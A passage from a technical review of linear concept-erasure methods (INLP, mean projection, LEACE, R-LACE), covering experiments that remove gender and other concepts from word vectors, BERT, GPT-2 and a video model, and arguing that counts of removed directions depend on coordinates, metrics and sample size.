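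They give another example in which the mismatch is larger. Two classes have means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and noise in the two coordinates is negatively correlated. The best probe direction is (1, 2), which gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first even though the class means differ only in the first. One round of INLP would leave 89 per cent of the distance between the means, and would reduce the accuracy of the best linear probe only from 99 to 90 per cent.

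Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert probe weights into the pattern the signal produces in the data. The least-squares probe direction is Σ⁻¹δ, so multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ gives the mean difference δ. Someone who has already trained a least-squares probe can therefore find the direction to remove with one more matrix multiplication.

The GloVe experiment resembles the example. The labels came from each word's position along the difference between "he" and "she", so a probe using that direction can separate the male words from the female ones without error. This direction was among the ten hand-picked ones, yet a classifier was still right 80.7 per cent of the time after all ten were removed. The class means still differ after this direction is removed because position along it is correlated with position along other directions.

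For least-squares probes, we can work out how many rounds INLP needs when the experimenter knows the true distribution. The first round removes Σ⁻¹δ. The direction removed in the second round is a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ, and each later round adds one more power of Σ⁻¹. INLP achieves exact erasure when the directions removed so far span δ. This takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal axes along which δ has some component. (The principal axes are the perpendicular directions in which the data vary without being correlated.)

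If the mean difference lies along a single principal axis, one round is enough. In the two-variable example, the difference has a component along two axes with different variances, so INLP needs two rounds. Measured data will almost always have a different variance along every axis, and the mean difference will have at least a small component along each of them. Exact erasure with INLP would then remove the whole space. In practice INLP stops sooner, because the remaining difference between the means eventually becomes too small to raise accuracy noticeably above chance.

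The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the kind of classifier it uses. Johansson points out that mean projection is the same as INLP with a nearest-centroid classifier. This classifier's weight vector is the difference between the class means, so INLP finishes after one round. The extra dimensions therefore come from repeatedly removing directions that are good for prediction, and an experimenter can avoid removing them by using a classifier that predicts less well.

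### The widest gap between two classes

In most of their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that find the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) argue in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that this makes SVMs a poor way to choose what to remove. If a line or plane can separate the classes, the gap depends only on the points at the outer edges of each class. The positions of the points inside don't affect the SVM's direction, but they do affect how well a classifier can predict the class after that direction is removed.

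Suppose there are 100 masculine nouns, 90 at (1, 1) and 10 at (1, −1), and 100 feminine nouns, 90 at (−1, −1) and 10 at (−1, 1). The gap between the classes is widest along the horizontal axis, so an SVM uses that axis and INLP removes it. A noun's height still predicts its gender correctly 90 per cent of the time, so one removal is not enough. If each class were evenly divided between its two points, the SVM would choose the same direction, but one removal would be enough because height would not help predict gender.

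Mean projection uses every point, but it doesn't completely solve this problem. After it makes the class means equal, a linear classifier can still be right 90 per cent of the time, because the ten outlying nouns in each class pull its mean towards them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can make mean projection work badly.

They therefore propose a second method, Tukey median projection, which replaces each class mean with a kind of median for several dimensions. To find the Tukey depth of a point, draw every possible line through it (or plane, in more dimensions) and find the smallest number of data points on either side, counting those on the line itself. A Tukey median is a point with the greatest depth. In the example the medians are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where most of the nouns are. The three methods compare as follows:

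| Direction removed | Distance left between the class means | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis (SVM) | 1.6 | 90% |
| Mean difference | 0 | 90% |
| Difference between Tukey medians | 0.28 | 55% |

Only mean projection meets *LEACE*'s definition of linear guardedness, while Tukey median projection comes much closer to meeting the accuracy definition that Ravfogel and colleagues used. So even the best single direction to remove depends on which definition of erasure is used.

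Tukey median projection guarantees that any linear classifier will afterwards misclassify at least as many points as the smaller of the two medians' depths. This guarantee is weak in the worst case, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that no single orthogonal projection can do much better. In 300 dimensions, with 7,500 words in the smaller class, there are possible datasets on which a linear classifier would make at most 25 errors after any single projection. Experiments show that one projection brings accuracy down to chance on real word vectors, but the geometry doesn't ensure this. Their experiments use mean projection because computing an exact Tukey median in hundreds of dimensions is very slow.

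### One projection compared with many

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe gender experiments with mean projection and INLP, which hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well. With only male and female words, a single mean projection reduced linear accuracy to 50.6 per cent, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51 per cent. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection removed two directions and reduced accuracy to 34.18 per cent, close to the one-third expected by chance. INLP reached 34.9 per cent after 12 rounds.

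Their effects on the rest of the space were quite different:

| Measure | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small nonlinear network at recovering gender | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Nearest neighbours that changed, for 40 random words (out of 120) | 43 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours that changed, for 22 given names (out of 66) | 56 | 24 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (0.373 before any edit) | 0.489 | 0.385 |

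The additional rounds of INLP moved given names away from other given names and towards surnames and places, which don't have a gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this movement. Before INLP, the nearest neighbour of "Robert" was "Richard"; afterwards it was "Pattinson". The nearest neighbour of "Sophia" became "Hagia". After mean projection, many of the new neighbours were still given names, and some were names of the opposite gender.

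The human similarity ratings come from SimLex-999, a list of word pairs, and the score is the correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the word vectors. This score rose after INLP, which was surprising because a projection can only discard information. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words have a large gender component that plays no part in human judgements of similarity. If so, the higher score might mean that INLP had removed more gender information than mean projection.

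Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by removing random directions, favouring those along which the data varied more. They ran each version 500 times. Thirty-five random removals alone raised the average score from 0.373 to 0.447. The average was 0.478 after one mean projection followed by 34 random removals, and 0.486 after eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random removals. INLP's own score of 0.489 was within the 95 per cent range for both combinations. Most of the improvement under INLP also came between rounds 8 and 14, when the classifier was already close to chance. The higher score therefore seems to come mainly from having fewer dimensions.

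They did the same with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for stereotypically male subjects, such as careers or mathematics. A score of zero means no association. On three versions of the test, the scores were 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110 after mean projection and 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310 after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing random directions after mean projection brought the average scores close to INLP's on the first two versions and close to zero on the third. But removing random directions alone usually made the scores slightly worse. Removing gender first was therefore necessary, but the later INLP rounds had no clear advantage over removing random directions.

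These controls cover only two measures on one set of word vectors, and one of the measures, WEAT, is a fragile test that uses only a few words. The controls also don't show that all of INLP's directions after the first were unrelated to gender, since accuracy fell gradually over about a dozen rounds. But they undermine the inference that, because more rounds changed the vectors more, they also removed more of the concept. This matters particularly for amnesic probing, where a drop in a network's performance might come from losing many dimensions rather than the concept.

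The results on biographies were closer. Mean projection used one direction for each of the 28 professions, while INLP used 100 to 300 rounds. With BERT, profession predictions were 75.2 per cent accurate after mean projection and 74.7 per cent accurate after INLP. INLP reduced the gap between men and women by 64 per cent, and mean projection reduced it by 52 per cent. With word counts, mean projection reduced the gap more, almost eliminating it. So the additional dimensions helped somewhat on one measure of fairness in BERT, although they weren't needed to hide gender from a linear classifier.

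### Training the eraser against the classifier

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the direction to remove by a different method. They fix the number of dimensions k to remove, and set a classifier and a projection against each other. The classifier has weights θ, and the projection P can be any orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The objective is

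min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where xₙ is a representation, yₙ is its label and ℓ is the classifier's loss. Training changes θ to lower the loss and changes P to raise it. In the two-variable example with k = 1, the best choice for P is to remove the horizontal axis, because every other choice in the earlier table leaves a probe with better than chance accuracy.

INLP solves only the minimization half of this problem. In each round, it finds the θ that minimizes the loss and removes that direction, without checking whether removing another direction would raise the loss more. Whether this works depends on the loss.

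Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP is optimal for losses based on a Rayleigh quotient, a ratio of the form θᵀAθ/θᵀθ, where the data determine a symmetric matrix A. The ratio is greatest when θ is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Once P has removed that eigenvector, the best remaining score is the second-largest eigenvalue. Removing any other single direction can't lower the score further, so the best direction for predicting the concept is also the best one to remove.

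Partial least squares, a regression method that finds the direction with the greatest covariance with the label, belongs to this group. With two classes, that direction is the mean difference, so INLP using partial least squares would remove it in the first round and finish. Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with partial least squares in their 2020 paper and remarked that maximizing covariance is less suitable for classification. An eraser should still remove the direction with the greatest covariance, although that direction may be worse for reading the concept.

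Ravfogel and colleagues show that for least-squares regression, the best direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the label. INLP is not optimal here because it removes the regression weights, which usually point in a different direction. The same problem arises with the losses used to train classifiers, such as cross-entropy, because a classifier also lowers its loss by using one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Ravfogel and colleagues had no formula for the solution for these losses, but they showed by experiment that INLP removes more dimensions than it needs to.

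The search over projections is difficult because an average of two projections is usually not a projection. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) therefore lets P be any weighted average of projections of the chosen rank, so that P can remove part of one direction and part of another. Training alternates between small changes to θ and to P. R-LACE then converts P to a true projection by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

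This procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that the loss did not settle smoothly. They periodically froze P, trained a new classifier on the projected vectors and checked its accuracy. They stopped when the new classifier was no more accurate than always guessing the most common class, which happened in every experiment if they trained for long enough.

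On GloVe, removing a single direction with R-LACE brought the accuracy of gender prediction down to almost 50 per cent. INLP had still not reached that level after removing 20 dimensions, a slower decline than Haghighatkhah and colleagues found. The results for BERT's representations of biographies, which the experimenters first reduced to 300 dimensions, show the difference clearly:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
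|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 dimensions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |

Removing one probe direction had almost no effect on how well a new probe could read gender, while removing one R-LACE direction reduced the new probe's accuracy to chance (53.52 per cent, from always guessing the more common gender). INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to do the same, and profession accuracy fell by seven points. Some of that loss comes from the choice of directions, since removing just as many dimensions with R-LACE lowered profession accuracy by less than two points.

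These results led Ravfogel and colleagues to withdraw their 2020 explanation. They write that they had earlier found several perpendicular classifiers that could each separate the genders, and had inferred that capturing gender fully takes many directions. In 2022, they found that removing one direction was enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender.

The theorem in *LEACE*, published a year later, implies that if an R-LACE search with one dimension fully succeeds under cross-entropy, it must find the mean difference, which mean projection computes by subtracting two averages. In practice, R-LACE's stopping test uses accuracy, so the search can also stop at another direction that brings accuracy close to chance.

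R-LACE also works on images, where the edit's effect is visible. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. For features such as glasses, smiles and beards, removing one direction was enough to bring linear classifiers to within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. The edit for glasses put something like sunglasses on every face. A classifier could then no longer distinguish the people who had originally worn glasses from those who hadn't, although the pattern for glasses was more common than before.

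### Removing gender from GPT-2

An informal experiment compared the two kinds of direction in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The experimenter collected sentences about men and women and trained a linear probe on the vectors that pass from layer 23 to layer 24 of the 48-layer model. Removing the probe's direction hardly changed the text that GPT-2 generated, and a new probe was still about 90 per cent accurate, compared with about 95 per cent for the first.

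Removing a single direction found by R-LACE reduced a new probe's accuracy to about 50 per cent. It also changed the text much more than removing the probe direction did, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The cosine between the R-LACE direction and the probe direction was 0.6. If the R-LACE direction was close to the mean difference, removing the probe direction would have left about 80 per cent of the distance between the class means, which fits the small drop in accuracy after that removal.

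The experimenter also reversed each vector's position along the R-LACE direction instead of setting it to a middle value. After a prompt about someone called Ezra, the unedited model used "he" in all three continuations, compared with two of three after the removal and none after the reversal. Three continuations are far too few to measure the size of an effect, but they suggest that the removal weakened GPT-2's tendency to write "he" without eliminating it.

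The experimenter's first interpretation was partly wrong because the titles of two plots were swapped. The vectors seemed to differ most along the probe direction, yet GPT-2 oddly seemed not to use it. The corrected plots showed that the vectors differed by larger amounts along the R-LACE direction, although the two groups of sentences overlapped less along the probe direction. The correction resolved that part of the puzzle but did not change the accuracies or the generated text. The experimenter later endorsed Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation of why a classifier's direction is a poor choice for removal.

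The change in the text is weaker evidence about where GPT-2 represents gender. Because the vectors vary more along the R-LACE direction, removing it changes them more, and this could affect the output for reasons unrelated to gender. When the experimenter repeated the test on GPT-Neo, a smaller model, the vectors had extremely large values along the R-LACE direction, and removing it damaged the model's writing on every subject. The experimenter was not confident that R-LACE had found the concept of gender in GPT-2.

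Shauli Ravfogel, first author on both the INLP and R-LACE papers, replied that the result had surprised his group too. R-LACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, and the proof failed for classification. He added that INLP needs many dimensions even on the data used to train it, so a failure to generalize to new data can't be the main explanation. He cautioned that both methods find directions from correlations between vectors and labels, and that these correlations don't establish what causes the network's behaviour.

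## Why a count of removed directions does not measure a concept

Ravfogel and colleagues gave up the idea that word vectors encode gender in dozens of separate directions, but other researchers still rely on the reasoning behind it. They reason that if each of 50 perpendicular probes can predict a concept, the concept seems to occupy 50 dimensions, and the network seems to spread it over many features instead of storing it as one quantity.

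The number of directions removed is not a reasonable way to measure a concept, because it depends on more than the information in the representation. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, how the experimenter trains the probes, and the amount of data.

### Motion in a video model

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used such a count to investigate whether video models represent motion as a physics engine does, with a few reusable variables such as speed and direction. Much of their work was on V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of videos. They rendered 392 short videos, each showing a ball moving in one of eight directions, and ran a procedure closely related to INLP, using linear probes that predict the sine and cosine of the direction.

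They report that direction requires roughly 40 to 50 features about a third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output. They take this as evidence that the model uses a distributed code rather than compact physical variables.

The count depends on the stopping rule and the data. One version stops when a probe explains less than 30 per cent of the variance in the target, and another stops at 10 per cent. The appendix describes the 10 per cent rule, and its table lists 136 dimensions for the concept of direction at layer 8. A steering experiment at the same layer used fewer videos and reached the 10 per cent limit after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions. The table lists exactly 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, which looks like the result of a cap on the number of probes. If each video contributed one averaged vector, 392 videos could not span 400 dimensions.

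The theorem on exact erasure gives a much smaller number. With eight directions of motion there are eight class means, so removing at most seven dimensions stops every linear probe from predicting the class. Removing at most two stops linear probes trained with squared error from predicting the sine and cosine of the direction. These limits come from the labels and would hold for any network, so they don't show that V-JEPA 2 represents motion compactly either.

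Much of the study's other evidence doesn't depend on the count. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, probes that distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones improve from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent accuracy. The direction of motion becomes readable at the same depth, while speed is readable from the earliest layers. Individual units at that depth respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, and together these directions cover the whole circle.

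Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention, only in the layers around that depth, between video patches close together in space and time. The proportion of variance in direction that a probe could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on possible and impossible videos fell from 78.3 to 61.7 per cent. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed, from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent.

The steering experiment used the probe directions but didn't rely on their count being a true dimension. It moved representations along the directions of 20 probes towards a single target direction of motion. Readings from a separate probe, trained on other videos, were then 11.9 degrees from the target on average, down from 82.9 degrees. With five probes or fewer, the error stayed above 50 degrees.

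This shows that changes within the chosen subspace affect an independent probe's output, but it doesn't show that steering needs dozens of dimensions. An experimenter who knows which way each ball is moving could add the difference between the average vector for the target direction and the average vector for the ball's own direction. Every linear probe's average output would then match its average output for the target direction, and these differences all lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions.

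The count does affect another of the study's conclusions, that the model doesn't reuse its representation of direction to judge whether a video is physically possible. This conclusion rests on the two subspaces being nearly perpendicular and overlapping no more than random ones would. But the overlap expected by chance grows with the size of the subspaces. The 136-dimensional direction subspace at layer 8 captures 13 per cent of the other subspace, and the 400-dimensional one at layer 20 captures 39 per cent. These figures almost exactly match the direction subspaces' shares of the 1,024 dimensions.

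### Six quantities and one concept

Jin, Dong and colleagues responded to this kind of inference in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* by separating several quantities that researchers might call a concept's dimension. The table gives the values of these quantities for the two-variable example from earlier sections, in which S and N are independent standard normal variables and the concept is the sign of S. The representation is either (S, N) or (S + aN, N), where a is any nonzero number.

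| Quantity | Meaning | (S, N) | (S + aN, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient dimension | Fewest linear combinations of the coordinates that keep all the information about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | Dimension of the mean-difference subspace | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | Smallest edit rank that meets a stated standard of erasure | 1 | 1 |
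| Iteration count | Number of removals before the procedure stops | 1 | 2 |
| Edit rank | Rank of the difference between the identity and the final edit | 1 | 2 |

The first four quantities agree here but can differ elsewhere. In the earlier example with masculine nouns at −2 and +2 and feminine nouns at 0, the class means are equal, so the cross-covariance rank is zero. The sufficient dimension is still one, because a noun's position determines its gender. The guarding rank is zero under linear guardedness and one under independence from the label. For motion, a single angle determines the label, but a probe for the angle's sine and cosine has two targets.

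Iteration count and edit rank, unlike the rest, describe what a particular procedure did. The two differ if one round removes several directions.

### How a shear changes the count

Changing (S, N) to (S + aN, N) is a shear, which slides each point sideways in proportion to its height. It loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first undoes it. For every linear probe on one representation, there is a linear probe on the other that makes the same predictions.

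In both representations, S is a linear combination of the coordinates, so the sufficient dimension is one. The guarding rank is also one in both, because a rank-one edit that sets the S part to zero leaves only N, which is independent of the concept, and a rank-zero edit would change nothing.

With (S, N), the least-squares probe direction is (1, 0), which is also the direction of the mean difference. INLP removes this direction and only N remains, so INLP stops after one round.

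With (S + aN, N), the class means still differ only in the first coordinate, because N averages zero in both classes. The covariance matrix is now

Σ = [1 + a², a; a, 1], with inverse Σ⁻¹ = [1, −a; −a, 1 + a²],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the inverse by the mean difference gives a probe direction of (1, −a). After INLP removes this direction, each vector's position along the remaining line is proportional to aS + (1 + a²)N. This is still correlated with the concept, so INLP removes that line too, and the count is two.

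Jin and colleagues prove that the result also holds for probes with a penalty on squared weights. If the penalty has strength λ in each coordinate system, the first probe direction is (1 + λ, −a). No finite penalty makes this direction parallel to the mean difference, so a second round is always necessary.

The second round may have little to remove. With no penalty, the correlation between S and what remains is about 0.45 when a = 1, but only about 0.1 when a is 0.1 or 10, where a new probe would be right about 53 per cent of the time. The theorem still gives a count of two because its procedure stops only when the probe's weights are exactly zero, but an experimenter using an ordinary accuracy threshold might well stop after one round.

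The video study's probes had two outputs, and each round removed both weight vectors. Jin and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this kind of probe. Let S and N each contain r independent normal variables, and let the probe predict every entry of S. With (S, N), one round removes r dimensions and erases S. With (S + aN, N), the first round again leaves aS + (1 + a²)N, whose r entries are all correlated with S, so a second round removes those as well. The edit rank rises from r to 2r, the dimension of the entire space, while the sufficient dimension and guarding rank remain r. For a probe with two outputs, the edit rank rises from two to four.

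The gap between the count and the number of target variables can be larger. Jin and colleagues also calculated the count for a representation that mixed eight independent normal variables, two of which made up the target. Each round removed one direction. The procedure stopped after two rounds when the mixing was only a rotation, but took eight rounds for all 50 mixings they tried that stretched some directions three times as much as others. Greater stretching gave the same result. They used exact covariances, so sampling error can't explain the difference. This fits the earlier finding that least-squares INLP needs more rounds when the data's variance differs between axes.

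### The same test with finite data

A researcher with a finite sample can't rely on the weights becoming exactly zero. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the video study's published procedure on artificial data. They drew random angles, let S be the sine and cosine of each angle, and let N be two noise variables with the same variance. The representation (S + aN, N) had four dimensions, and removing two was always enough to hide the angle.

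They followed the published settings, including the Adam training algorithm, 100 passes through the data and a fixed set of held-out examples. They accepted a removal only if the probe explained at least 10 per cent of the variance in the held-out targets and had an average angular error of at most 80 degrees. With 4,000 examples and no shear, none of 20 runs accepted a second removal. All 20 runs accepted one with a = 1, and also with each of the four other values of a they tested between 0.5 and 2. A weaker shear of 0.25 never led to a second removal, as one would expect when too little remains to pass the threshold.

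With a = 1, the procedure accepted 5.75 removals on average, even though the experimenters stopped two of the runs at a limit of eight. The video study calculated the dimension by doubling the number of probes. That rule would give an average of 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space.

The rule fails because it assumes that each round removes two new directions. The earlier proof that INLP's probe directions are perpendicular doesn't cover Adam, because Adam rescales each weight's updates separately. With Adam, the directions may not be perpendicular, so the product of the projections may not be a projection. In these runs, the edit rank had reached four, but the edited vectors still occupied about two dimensions.

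Sample size also affected the count. With 1,000 examples and a = 1, 15 of 20 runs accepted a second removal. With 500 examples, 9 of 20 runs accepted one even without a shear. The video study had fewer than 500 examples and many more coordinates, but these simulations can't show how much of its count was due to sampling error or to the choice of coordinates. Jin and colleagues didn't use the original video activations or repeat the steering experiment, and they had to choose how many examples to process at a time because the video study doesn't report that number.

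### Hand contact in V-JEPA 2

Jin and colleagues tested whether coordinates also matter for a trained network. They took V-JEPA 2's representations of photographs and tried to erase information about whether a hand was touching an object. They compared erasure in the original coordinates with erasure after five invertible mixings that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. After each erasure, they converted the vectors back to the original coordinates so that new probes always worked in the same space.

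They measured readability by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen contact image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without contact. Random guessing gives 0.5. To avoid reusing data, they divided the images into three groups with no source video in common. They used the first group to determine which directions to remove, the second to train a new probe for each mixing and number of removals, and the third to test each probe.

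Before any removal, the AUROC was 0.822 in every case. After ten removals, it was 0.665 when erasing in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 when erasing in the mixed ones. It was higher with mixing in all 25 combinations of mixing and data split, by 0.075 to 0.155. An experimenter who stopped at a fixed AUROC could therefore remove a different number of directions depending on the coordinates, even with the same photographs and labels.

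Standardizing the coordinates, so that each has the same variance, doesn't solve the problem, because it can undo a separate rescaling of each coordinate but not a mixture of coordinates. In a separate test on validation images, Jin and colleagues restandardized after mixing. The AUROC after ten removals was still 0.791 for mixings with a tenfold difference in stretching, compared with 0.599 without mixing. Twenty random rotations made no meaningful difference, because rotations don't change lengths or angles.

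These tests show that the choice of coordinates can matter in real features, but they don't measure how much a typical change of coordinates would matter. The main tests used one V-JEPA 2 model and five chosen mixings. The contact label is imperfect because whether the photograph contains a marked object almost determines it. Jin and colleagues describe the image study as exploratory because they had already used the validation data to make choices and had evaluated many earlier configurations on the official test set. They also restrict their conclusions to linear representations and edits, and don't claim to have found the dimension of contact.

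### One direction that looks like many

A concept can remain readable after erasure because the experimenter removed a slightly wrong direction. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,024 independent normal variables and a label equal to the sign of the first. Removing the first coordinate would erase the concept completely, but they instead estimated the mean difference from a sample, projected it out, and trained a new probe on separate data.

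| Examples used to estimate the direction | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

Small errors in a thousand coordinates add up. With 100 examples, the estimated mean difference is typically about 76 degrees from the true one, so removing it leaves 97 per cent of the distance between the true class means. With 8,000 examples, the angle is still about 24 degrees. Someone who concluded from the AUROC of 0.881 that the concept has other dimensions would be wrong.

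LEACE showed the same pattern on the contact photographs when Jin and colleagues combined it with a covariance estimate designed for small samples. A new probe's AUROC fell from 0.876 with the eraser fitted to 100 images to 0.647 with 6,000. The concept's true guarding rank in these photographs is unknown, so the probe's remaining ability to detect the concept might come from estimation error, a true difference that the edit missed, or both.

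### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

The problem with INLP's count comes from using the probe's weights both to score representations and as a direction to remove. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes each representation x to Ax. The mean difference δ then becomes Aδ. To give every input the same score as before, the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

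*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a displacement and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. It proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule except sending everything to zero converts probe weights to displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, often called the metric, which defines lengths and angles.

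INLP makes this conversion in every round. Its projection I − wwᵀ uses w both to calculate a score and as the direction to subtract. With (S, N), the probe direction is right for both uses, but after the shear it is right only for calculating the score.

Guarding rank doesn't have this problem. If P erases a concept from x, then APA⁻¹ erases it from Ax and has the same edit rank. If the experimenter replaces each vector v in the mean-difference subspace with Av, the subspace's coordinates change, but it is still spanned by the differences between the class means.

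With two classes, LEACE uses the probe only to calculate the score and the mean difference δ only as the direction to subtract. It therefore makes the same edit in either coordinate system, apart from the change of coordinates itself. Mean projection uses δ for both, so after a change of coordinates it removes the corresponding subspace, but the subspace it retains may not correspond to the one it retained before.

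INLP's entire sequence of edits can survive too, if the metric changes with the coordinates. For a positive-definite matrix G, one can replace the first projection with

x → x − Gw(wᵀx)/(wᵀGw).

Ordinary INLP uses G = I to define which directions are perpendicular. In the new coordinates, the experimenter replaces G with AGAᵀ and uses it in later rounds. Jin and colleagues prove that every edit then corresponds to an edit in the original coordinates with the same scores, edit rank and stopping count. The probes in the two coordinate systems must also correspond in every round, so any penalty on probe weights has to change with the coordinates.

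Setting G equal to the covariance matrix Σ meets the condition on the metric, because the covariance of Ax is AΣAᵀ. For a least-squares probe, Σw is the mean difference, so with two classes the first round is the LEACE edit and leaves nothing for a second round to remove. In the eight-variable calculation, the covariance metric gave a count of two for every mixing. But if the estimated covariance is adjusted for small samples, for example by moving it towards the identity matrix, it generally no longer meets the condition.

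### Is there a right metric?

Requiring the count to be the same in all coordinates doesn't determine which metric to start with. Jin and colleagues note that any positive-definite metric meets this requirement if it is transformed correctly with the coordinates, and different metrics can give different counts. After one removal on the contact photographs, for example, the AUROC was 0.827 with the ordinary metric and 0.586 with a covariance metric. A covariance metric also depends on the dataset, so selecting different photographs could change it even if the network stayed the same.

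Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives a reason to be cautious about accepting the coordinates that training produced. If the next layer multiplies a representation by a matrix, we can make an invertible change to the representation and a compensating change to the matrix without changing the output. The cosine between two representations can still change, so what the network computes doesn't determine it.

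This argument applies to some parts of the network more than others. In ordinary attention, a transformer compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products, so a change to the queries can cancel a matching change to the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles among queries or among keys aren't properties of the function the network computes. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, so it doesn't rule out using angles there. Most transformers rescale the residual vector according to its size before a layer uses it, and a later matrix can't generally undo a shear's effect on that size. Ordinary length therefore affects the computation, but this doesn't make a probe's weight vector the right direction to remove.

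Yao and colleagues accept that an experimenter can study the geometry of one trained network in its own set of coordinates, but they argue that anyone who wants to generalize must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The video study's table of dimensions comes from a single trained network.

Another option is to base the metric on the meanings of words. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a causal inner product, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as gender and language. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" include every combination of male or female and English or French.

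Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model, where the dot product of a context vector and the vector for each possible next word determines that word's probability. Multiplying the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ leaves every probability unchanged, so training on those probabilities can't single out an inner product. They therefore assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any concept that can vary separately.

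Making concepts perpendicular narrows the choice of inner product but doesn't fix the concepts' relative lengths, which leaves as many free numbers as the vectors have entries. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to one. With that choice, the inner product is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Multiplying a concept's direction in the space of word vectors by this inverse gives the direction to add to a context vector to change that concept.

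Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and many exceptions involved related concepts, such as different verb forms. When they added the direction for changing male to female after the words "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". In another test, the same kind of edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

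*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) challenges the evidence from perpendicular directions. It reports that such directions appear practically everywhere, even where the theory implies they shouldn't. Yao and colleagues summarize the objection as being that random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, and whitening can make them more so. The steering results don't depend on that argument, but they test whether the inner product is useful for changing the next word, not whether it is the only correct one.

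The causal inner product also applies to the model's final step, whereas most erasure experiments edit intermediate layers. Park and colleagues leave its extension to those layers for future work. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a geometry based on how representations determine output probabilities. It proves that a steering method based on this geometry changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. The proof is a reason to use the geometry for controlling outputs, but it covers only representations that directly define the output probabilities, so it doesn't supply a metric for counting a concept's dimensions in an earlier layer.

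## When correlated features decide which subspace is removed

Changing coordinates changes how the mean-difference subspace is written, but the differences between the class means still span it. Changing the dataset can produce a different subspace, because the class means are averages over the inputs the experimenter collected and labelled. They reflect everything that differs on average between the labelled groups, including features that tend to accompany the concept. Even with unlimited data and an exact eraser, an experimenter may therefore remove a direction that partly encodes one of those features.

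### Gender and profession in one sample

Suppose a network represents each biography with two numbers. The first is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the second is 1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse. Individual biographies deviate from these values, but the deviations average to zero in every group. The sample contains 100 men, 80 of them professors, and 100 women, 20 of them professors. The average man is at (1, 0.6) and the average woman is at (−1, −0.6), so the mean difference for gender is (2, 1.2), which is 31 degrees from the gender axis.

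If the experimenter resamples so that half of each gender are professors, no biography's representation changes, but the mean difference becomes (2, 0). Other samples give other lines:

| Sample | Men who are professors | Women who are professors | Mean difference for gender | Angle from the gender axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | (2, 1.2) | 31° |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | (2, 0) | 0° |
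| Reversed | 20% | 80% | (2, −1.2) | −31° |
| Fewer professors | 31% | 3% | (2, 0.56) | 16° |

In the last sample, only one person in ten is a professor. The line moves even though men still make up 80 per cent of professors and 20 per cent of nurses.

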